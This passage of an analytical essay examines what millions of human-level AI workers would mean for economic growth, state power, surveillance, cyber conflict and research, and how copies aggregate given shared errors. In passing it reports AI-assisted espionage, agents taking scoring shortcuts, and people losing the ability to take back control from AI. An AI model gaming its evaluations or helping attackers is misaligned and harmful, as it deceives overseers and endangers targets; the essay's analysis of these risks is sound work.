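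The ten-task example gives a separate reason to want AI that complements people. Once AI does nine of the tasks in unlimited quantity, adding more copies does not raise output. A tool that doubled what each person achieves on the tenth task would double output, even if nobody changed tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti for modelling each task as done by either a person or a machine, so that a better machine never makes people better at the tasks they still do. In practice, people often use AI as a partner, as a nurse might use it to decide which patient to see first. AI that reasons only as well as a professional could still be a valuable partner, because it is always available and can provide information the nurse lacks.

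### How long the limits would last

Weak links also attract investment. In the ten-task example, the remaining human task starts with 10% of spending. If AI does 100 times as much of the other nine and nobody switches tasks, the human task's share rises to 92%, so automating even part of it would be very profitable. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this incentive out, because in the model new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Inventors would probably concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. Investment can produce better robot hands, but it is less clear that it can shorten a five-year trial or persuade voters to accept an AI judge.

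Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that automating new tasks matters more than speeding up those already automated. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had improved just as they did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain) up to 2023 would have disappeared. The direction of this result is plausible, but the number is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT to determine which tasks firms had automated in each year. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

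They also simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast case starts too high, with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate. The slow case relies on a past in which no machine could reason as well as a professional. Neither is a good guide to an economy with millions of AI workers, but together they show how strongly growth depends on how quickly automation reaches new tasks.

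Jones adds that weak links may bring forward the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. An economy has to improve nearly all of its links to produce more, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking one. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack would be less certain to succeed with human-level AI than with superhuman AI, but many copies could search for a weakness at once, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI.

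## The view that the main effect is on power

Some security scholars and heads of AI companies expect AI labour to matter first as a source of power, because a state could use AI agents against a rival before its own economy had grown. The 7 million worker-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI would barely change world output, even if they could do every job. But 7 million programmers, analysts and planners would be far more than any intelligence service employs, and whoever controlled them could assign them all to one purpose on the same day. In a contest between states, having more AI workers than a rival matters even if they add little to the output that economists study.

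### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this view its best-known image in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he described "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee does, and can carry out tasks that last days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in late January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

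Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million such minds appears somewhere in the world around 2027, and that the national security adviser of a major state has to assess the danger. This country takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. The adviser would want to know what the new country intends, whether terrorists could use some of its people, and whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put millions of people elsewhere out of work.

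In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei raises the number to 100 million and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He suggests that a state three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the question. He uses the argument to oppose selling advanced chips to China, and blocking those sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he includes AI companies among the groups that might misuse such power, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

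His numbers are large even for the AI industry. Fifty million minds working around the clock at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as 1.5 billion people working eight-hour shifts. At 15 worker-equivalents per chip, they would need about 100 million H100-equivalents, six to eight times as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given task to a third each year, the requirement would fall to about 11 million after two years, though a genius might need more computation than GPT-5 does. Fifty million ordinary worker-equivalents would need only about 3.3 million chips, roughly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

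### If the geniuses were ordinary professionals

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) gives an example much closer to human-level reasoning. Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to 1 million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Although none of them would be better than the best people already in the job, Mitre expects that they could seriously upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks.

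Some of Amodei's claims do depend on genius. He worries that AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines, which would weaken a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. Capable professionals in navies have worked on that problem for decades. Adding AI workers of the same ability might solve it sooner, but only if people of that ability can solve it at all. He also compares a war against the country of geniuses to one between humans and mice, which makes no sense if both sides reason equally well. His "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser on grand strategy, would be more like a very large foreign ministry that is well informed and works around the clock, but has no better judgment than human diplomats.

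The claim that a three-year lead would leave rivals as outmatched as swordsmen is harder to support. A workforce of ordinary professionals could produce better weapons than a rival's only if it also made research much faster, which would have to be shown separately. Even then, the weapons would still have to go through testing and production.

### What such a workforce could do

AI that reasons only as well as people would be almost as useful for surveillance as AI that reasons better, because surveillance takes a lot of reading but little brilliance. If a country's 100 million adults each said or wrote 10,000 words a day, more than 8 million people would have to read full time, at 250 words a minute, to get through it all. The same words come to about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 7% of the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could produce each day in 2025, and it usually costs less for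 a model to read a token than to write one.

Recording and transcribing the conversations would add to the cost, and the AI would make mistakes. If it wrongly marked 1% of people as disloyal, the list would contain a million innocent names. A court would be more concerned about this than a secret police force would. Amodei thinks the US Constitution probably wouldn't stop the government from recording all conversations in public places. Until now, the volume of conversation has made such recordings hard to use.

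Having many copies also helps in cyber operations. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same point as Jones about weak links, that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. If one copy had a 0.1% chance of finding such a flaw, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent copies would find it is 63%, and with 5,000 copies it is 99%. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the true figures would be lower.

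Defenders can also run thousands of copies, and they can start first if they get the model before attackers do. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that browsers such as Chrome get frequent repairs, while the software in power grids and waterworks can go without them for years, sometimes because the equipment can't stop running or because the supplier has gone out of business. AI that only matched a good security researcher could therefore be much more dangerous to a waterworks than to a browser.

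In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. By the company's account, AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and some of the model's reported findings were false. The case is better evidence that AI can save attackers labour than that it can outwit defenders. It also complicates the idea that an AI workforce serves its owner, because the attackers used a commercial product from a rival country.

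Amodei makes a stronger claim about a later model in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he says that Claude Mythos Preview changed cybersecurity worldwide and proved that AI models now matter strategically. The ability to find dangerous flaws would justify a government's attention, but it wouldn't by itself show that the model's owner could gain a lasting advantage over another state, because the victims can repair the flaws and build similar models.

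Speed helps most when a contest consists mainly of thinking. If a network's defenders need an hour to discuss each suspicious event, agents that work several times as fast can take several more steps before the defenders respond. But faster planning does not shorten a fleet's voyage across an ocean. Hendrycks and colleagues are more concerned about what competition in speed would do to the people nominally in charge. A commander who insists on reviewing every decision will be slower than an opponent who doesn't, and a company whose managers review every decision has the same problem. Each decision to hand more work to AI may be sensible, but together they could leave people unable to take control back. This can happen even if AI reasons no better than people, provided that it reasons much faster.

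### Workers who need not be persuaded or paid

Amodei argues that autocracies are limited in their cruelty by their need for people to carry out orders, such as soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and that AI could remove this limit. He is particularly afraid of a drone army that a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation. Democracies would also be at risk, because many of their protections against a seizure of power depend on soldiers and officials who would refuse an unlawful order. The argument applies even if AI is no cleverer than a good officer, provided it is competent and obedient.

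AI systems might not obey orders. Amodei describes them as unpredictable and hard to control, and a ruler who dismissed most of the army and relied on them would be taking a considerable risk. Developers could also build in some of the resistance that soldiers now provide. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. Developers could train the weapons to recognise lawful authority, or give a legal panel an off switch. But the government buying the weapons would usually be the one whose power these measures are meant to limit.

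Rulers also depend on people for money. Kulveit and colleagues develop this point in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose influence without a coup or AI rebellion. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, summarises their argument that governments respond to citizens partly because citizens do the work that growth depends on. If AI did most of that work, governments would need their citizens' support less and would respond to them less.

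*Position* compares this to states that live on oil. A government that earns its revenue from oil has less reason to educate people or keep them employed, and one that earned it from data centres might behave the same way. Some writers call this danger the intelligence curse. The comparison is useful, but *Position* overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Saudi government spends heavily on its citizens but gives them very little say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. These cases suggest that people could be comfortable without having much power, and that the institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter a lot.

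That is why *Position* proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to help citizens. But a tax on tokens would make the state more dependent on AI companies for income. Whether citizens benefit would depend on whether they could still vote out a government that kept the proceeds.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because voters losing their jobs would still have votes for a time and could use them to slow AI down. A society with failing institutions might also struggle to finance new chip factories. But even if models never improved again, an AI workforce at the level of ordinary professionals could weaken people's bargaining position, since firms and governments could keep adding copies.

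### Two approaches to national security

RAND's five problems and *Superintelligence Strategy* cover many of the same dangers but differ on which advantage would be decisive. Mitre lists a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in the balance of power, AI that helps non-experts build dangerous weapons, AI that acts outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself. He offers the list for testing any defence strategy and doesn't predict which problem will come first. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, he argues that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more to the balance of power than inventing it.

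Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on chips and on being first. They argue that AI agents effectively turn capital into labour, so a nation's power will depend less on its population and more on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. But they are mostly concerned with superintelligence, not with AI that reasons only as well as people. They imagine a developer building an excellent AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, making 10,000 copies of it and having the copies design their successors. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

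They expect rivals to respond before such a project succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage, which might escalate from covert interference in training to missile strikes on data centres. There are precedents for considering such attacks. The United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, so the precedents are better evidence that states would consider sabotage than that they would carry it out.

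Mitre fears that states might attack because they misjudge what a rival's AI can do. MAIM can keep the peace only if each side can tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance and knows how the other will respond to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and recommend being open about data centres, building them away from cities and giving clear warnings.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down. It also warns of military escalation. If data centres became very hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would become much less stable.

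MAIM is also poorly suited to an AI workforce of human quality. An attacker can delay a large training run by damaging the site where it happens. But once a model exists, its owner can keep copies elsewhere and run them on the same chips used for ordinary commercial work. To destroy that workforce, a rival would have to attack much of a country's computing industry, which would look like the start of a war. It would also be hard to say in advance what would justify the attack, since there may be no single point at which the growing number of copies becomes intolerable.

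Data centres are still vulnerable to attack. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including the site OpenAI plans to use in the United Arab Emirates. It also cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting broke out between Iran and the United States.

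### Why an advantage might not last

A country of geniuses is most frightening if only one side has it. Amodei accepts that rivals with comparable AI could defend themselves, but fears that the leader could use each generation of AI to build the next and move further ahead. If AI stays at human level, the leader loses its advantage in quality as soon as a rival's model reaches that level. The sides then differ only in how many copies they run, how fast those copies work, and how well each side uses them.

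Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's models and similar ones as not too far behind the best in quality. Their weights are open, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them. A government could therefore have a workforce slightly less capable than the leader's but entirely under its own control. A lead in chips may last longer than a lead in model quality. Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in its ability to mass-produce advanced chips. If two countries' chip stocks both tripled every year, the one that was a year behind would always have a third as many copies as the leader, even with an identical model.

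Having three times as many analysts would be a real advantage, but a far smaller one than Marines would have over swordsmen. The country with fewer might still have enough to protect its networks and plan its defence. Amodei worries that even with this balance between countries, each government could repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to protect them. Rivals' access to similar systems therefore protects against conquest much better than against repression at home.

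Force also needs physical means. Amodei replies that AI can take over existing machines, help to build new ones and direct people remotely, as many human leaders already do. None of this requires genius. But 10 million AI engineers working on drones would still need motors, explosives and factories, and their opponent could bomb the factories. Amodei acknowledges in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world may limit it. A state with a large industrial base would get more from the same number of AI engineers than one with little industry, so AI could reinforce existing strength instead of replacing it.

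Some historical evidence supports the view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that the United States overtook Britain industrially because it trained enough engineers to spread new machinery through many industries, not because it dominated invention. On this view, a country with slightly worse AI in every ministry, factory and regiment could be stronger than the country that invented the best model. The comparison is weaker for AI agents that can do some of the engineers' work themselves, but an army still has to decide what to let them do and change its command structure to match.

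### Who holds the chips

If many groups can obtain a professional-level model, power depends heavily on who has the chips to run it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of chip counts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI calls tentative. The last column multiplies them by the earlier figure of 15 worker-equivalents per chip, as if every chip ran only GPT-5.

| Company | H100-equivalents | Possible worker-equivalents |
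|---|---|---|
| Google, whole company | about 4 million running | 60 million |
| Meta, whole company | 2.3 million owned, not all running | up to 35 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 26 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 15 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 9 to 10.5 million |

These totals far exceed the number of AI workers any of the companies could spare, because the chips have other uses. Google gives about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, which serves customers including Anthropic, so some chips are counted in two rows.

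OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025, but their share could grow quickly. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples. They would then have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't predict this, and notes that they would eventually run into the limits of total chip production.

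The chips are much more concentrated by country. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. With 12 to 16 million chips then running, that implies roughly 135 to 180 million possible worker-equivalents in the United States and fewer than 12 million in the EU. The American lead depends partly on how quickly companies can build data centres. A large one takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a further year's delay would drop the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries they studied, ranked by the value of a new data centre to its owner.

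A company can host the chips that an AI workforce runs on without controlling that workforce. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, so its workforce now runs on a direct competitor's chips. A chip owner could refuse to renew a developer's contract, and the developer could withhold its best model from the chip owner's other customers.

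Amodei warns that a state with large foreign-owned data centres on its territory could seize them and use the AI for its own purposes. He considers this a smaller danger than China's AI programme, because having the chips would not enable such a state to develop the next generation of models. But if it had a copy of a model as capable as ordinary professionals, it would already have a large AI workforce.

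## Do many copies add up like many people?

Every count of AI workers so far, from the 7 million that OpenAI might deploy to Amodei's 10 million military strategists, assumes that a thousand copies do a thousand times as much work as one. That isn't always true of people either. A thousand lawyers can't draft one contract a thousand times faster than one lawyer can. Copies of an AI model would add up better than people on some kinds of work and worse on others.

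Many copies are most likely to add up like many people when their tasks are separate. An insurer with half a million claims can give each copy its own pile. The copies don't need to talk to each other, and twice as many copies settle twice as many claims. But even then, the copies' mistakes follow a different pattern from people's. Suppose that in an ordinary month human adjusters misjudge 2% of claims, each for their own reasons. Copies of one model also misjudge 2%, but nearly all of their mistakes are on claims for hail damage, and they get nearly every hail claim wrong. In the month after a hailstorm, when half of the claims might be for hail, the people would still get about 2% wrong, while the copies would get nearly half wrong.

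When many copies work on one problem together, what they have in common matters more.

### Errors that copies share

Organisations often ask several people to judge the same case because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a bank asks 11 reviewers whether a small firm will repay its loan, and each reviewer is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model that misreads the accounts of seasonal businesses, which make up a fifth of the applicants. Each copy is right 30% of the time on seasonal businesses and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average is still 70%.

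| Number of reviewers | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Five independent reviewers do better than any number of copies. A group of 101 copies does slightly worse than a group of 11, because the smaller group occasionally gets a seasonal business right by luck.

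A similar rule applies to estimates, such as forecasts of next year's sales. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $n$ forecasts is only as accurate as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent forecasters, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any minds that share errors, however capable they are. It also holds for people who learned from the same textbook.

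AI models share many errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, so better models may not be more independent. However, some wrong answers would tempt anyone, and the study did not compare the models with people on these questions.

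The same paper simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for a job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Human recruiters would also agree with each other to some extent, since some applicants are unsuitable. But a good applicant whom one model underrates can't count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

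*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, though giving weak models the same vote as the best one probably hurt too. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who could recognise a correct answer would have gained a lot from having all 15.

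For some work, a computer can recognise which attempts succeeded. A programmer can run tests on 250 attempted repairs and keep one that passes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had one model attempt a set of real software issues repeatedly. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved in a single attempt. But if each attempt counts as a copy, 250 copies solved only three and a half times as many issues as one. If the attempts had been independent and the issues equally hard, five attempts would have solved more than 56%. The model failed on some issues nearly every time. Human programmers also find some issues harder than others, but a second programmer may know something that the first one doesn't.

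### Ideas that copies share

A drug company looking for new compounds wants varied proposals more than a vote. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much language models' answers vary when there is no single right answer. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

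These scores exaggerate the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to one request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but others compared time to a pickpocket or a glacier. Many people would also compare time to a river, and neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether 50 copies are less varied than 50 people.

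Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This matters for an AI workforce because identical copies can be given different instructions. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with three small open models in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. On school mathematics problems, a majority vote of eight agents with the same assigned role was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 89.7% for 16 such agents and 93.7% for eight agents with different roles. Across seven sets of tasks, two agents of different kinds could match or beat 16 identical ones.

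Yang and colleagues explain this by counting "effective channels", or lines of reasoning that don't repeat each other. If each new channel supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the information still missing, then after $K$ channels at most

$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

of it is still missing. With $\alpha$ at one half, three different channels leave an eighth. Sixteen copies that all reason in the same way are a single channel and leave half.

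The figures come from models far weaker than the best of 2026, so the point at which extra agents stopped helping is a poor guide to current systems. The extra agents stopped helping because a second copy with the same instructions and information mostly repeats the first, which would be true of any identical minds. But a thousand copies that each read a different archive will find different facts, just as a thousand people would. I think problems where nobody knows which directions are worth trying are harder, because the copies and their manager may all overlook the same promising direction.

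### Steps in sequence and time spent coordinating

If solving a case takes 30 one-hour interviews, and each interview reveals whom to interview next, a thousand detectives still need 30 hours. An AI that did each step five times as fast would need six hours. This limit applies to people and AIs alike, so some firms would accept fewer copies of an AI if each copy ran faster.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared work that splits into parts with work that doesn't. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as a single agent or as a team organised in one of four ways. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator got 63% of the tasks right, compared with 35% for a single agent. One member of the team could read a company's official filings while another followed news about regulation.

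On planning tasks in the video game *Minecraft*, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. The team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages. Across all the tasks and types of team, the average effect of using a team instead of a single agent was close to zero.

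Discussion also grew faster than team size. A single agent took about 7 reasoning turns per task. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to results from small teams and predict that a team of ten would take 157 turns, or about 16 per member. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while a coordinated team of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from each member after the fifth. Except in *Minecraft*, teams also helped less where a single agent already did well, and they tended to lower performance where its success rate was above about 45%. If that pattern lasts, teams of better models will be useful only for harder work.

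In the main experiment, the whole team had the same computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. This tests whether a fixed budget goes further when several agents share it. A firm that doubles its AI workforce normally doubles the budget too, so the results don't show that a tenth AI worker adds nothing. The test also used far fewer agents than the thousands or millions in the headcounts.

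*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed. Its title refers to Frederick Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that a team of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and nearly half a million for a thousand. Companies cope by having most people talk only to a few colleagues and a manager, and AI teams can do the same. The effort each message takes is more specific to today's models, which have to write out what they know in words. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that models might one day share their internal states directly, which would make coordination easier but wouldn't reduce the number of steps that have to be done in order.

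### Breadth and the division of labour

Human teams accept the cost of coordination because nobody has time to learn everything. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that this cost usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. In their model, a specialist who concentrates on fewer tasks becomes better at them, but a larger team of specialists loses more to misunderstandings, shirking and disputes. With the level of general knowledge held fixed, a simple version is

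$$y=n^{\theta}-c\,(n-1)$$

where $y$ is output per person, $n$ is the number of specialists in the team, $\theta$ is the gain from specialising and $c$ is the coordination cost that each additional member imposes on everyone.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1. A person who does everything alone produces 1. The best team has five specialists. Each would produce 1.62 if they didn't have to coordinate, but coordination reduces that to 1.22. One AI copy with the skills of all five would produce the full 1.62, about a third more per worker, without reasoning better than any of them. It can have all five sets of skills because the developer trains the model once and spreads the cost over every copy.

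Becker and Murphy give a human example of the same saving. An economist and a lawyer can work together on the effects of a law, but it is easier if one person has trained in both subjects. They note that fewer people combine economics with medicine, because a medical degree takes much longer. A single AI model can be trained in all these fields. But the calculation assumes that the copy is as good as a specialist in each of its fields, and one weak field could ruin the whole job.

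*The Demand for Coordination*, a theoretical paper about firms, finds that easier communication often reduces specialisation, because workers with broad tasks benefit most from talking to each other. A workforce of generalist copies that constantly exchange information would fit that result.

### Copying the best worker and sharing what copies learn

Dwarkesh Patel expects copies to work together far better than people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, he imagines Google with a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers. A firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. AI managers copied from the chief executive would all share the same aims, so the firm would lose nothing to employees who wanted something else. Patel says he is only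 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

Copying an outstanding person, as Karnofsky's duplicator does, improves the quality of a workforce as well as its size. This gain requires no reasoning beyond the human level, and a simple headcount doesn't measure it. But a firm that filled every post with copies of its best engineer would also have his blind spots in every post. Patel sees a related danger in overly large firms, whose internal plans could drift from what customers want. He relies on profits and losses to correct them.

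Sharing lessons is a more certain advantage. Suppose one employee discovers that a supplier's valves fail in cold weather and writes a 750-word note. At 250 words a minute, a thousand colleagues would spend a total of 50 hours reading it. For a thousand copies of an AI, reading the same note would take about a million tokens and cost less than $10 at the GPT-5 prices given earlier. But a mistaken note would spread just as fast.

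Patel goes further and imagines a central AI that absorbs everything its copies have learned, with almost no misunderstanding between them. No current system does this. If one did, the copies would have much less to explain to each other, but they would also become more alike.

Identical knowledge has a further drawback. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a standard model of how firms organise experts, in which less knowledgeable workers attempt every problem and pass on those they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. AI in this model turns compute into agents that all know the same amount, so unlike in a larger human workforce, a copy can never solve a problem that another copy couldn't solve.

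Suppose each copy can solve the easiest 60% of problems, and a human expert the easiest 80%. A copy that gets stuck gains nothing by asking another copy, because they all fail on the same problems, but the expert can sometimes help. If answering a question takes her a tenth of the time that a whole job takes, she can answer the questions of 25 copies. Together they solve 20 problems in the time it would take them to solve 15.8 working separately. Her answers add 5 solved problems, compared with the 0.8 she would add by doing jobs herself.

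The result depends on ranking all knowledge on one scale. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), a person and an AI can each know more than the other about some things, so together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. Two different AI models could also gain this way, but two copies of one model could not unless they had different information or experience.

### Nine copies on one research problem

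*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project published in April 2026, tested several of these effects at once. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to work on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI cleverer than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Each agent had its own workspace, but all could post findings to a shared forum and use each other's code.

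Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But they ran for 800 hours in total, about seven times the two people's combined hours (assuming eight-hour days), and they were free to invent methods. The comparison also doesn't include a single agent running for 800 hours, so it isn't evidence that nine copies do nine times the work of one.

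Wen and colleagues also tried giving each agent a different direction to explore. That team improved faster and reached a higher score than a team of nine without assigned directions, whose agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. This is the shared-ideas problem in actual research, and a short instruction to each agent considerably reduced it. Another model might need less prompting, but identical researchers who start from the same instructions would always run some risk of converging on the same ideas.

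The researchers suggest that thousands of such agents could compress months of human research into hours. But each training run took up to two hours, so in six hours the agents could finish only a few rounds of experiments in which one result shaped the next. Thousands of agents would have to choose most of their experiments before learning anything from each other. That would work for testing a long list of ideas, but not for a line of research in which each discovery suggests the next question.

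A computer could also score every attempt, which helped. Even so, the agents found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer in one set of mathematics questions was often the right one. The best method also worked on separate tests in mathematics and coding, but another worked in mathematics and failed in coding. When the researchers applied one of the agents' leading methods to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

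## Do more and faster researchers speed up research?

Many of the larger predictions about AI depend on faster research. In Karnofsky's thought experiment, growth accelerates only if the duplicated people have new ideas. Similarly, a state with millions of AI professionals could build much better weapons than its rivals only if its research ran much faster. Most of the evidence so far comes from AI research, because AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones.

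### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be the level of technology in a field. In AI, it stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. In simplified form, $A$ grows at the rate

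$$g=\theta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $R$ is research effort, for now just the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 3.2 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so $\lambda$ may be lower for them than for people.

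The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each time the technology doubles, a fixed number of researchers improve it half as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

A one-time increase in the number of researchers therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 1 and research effort was already growing steadily. If the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold, growth jumps to 3.2 times its old rate and then falls back as the easier ideas run out. The technology ends up about 3.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

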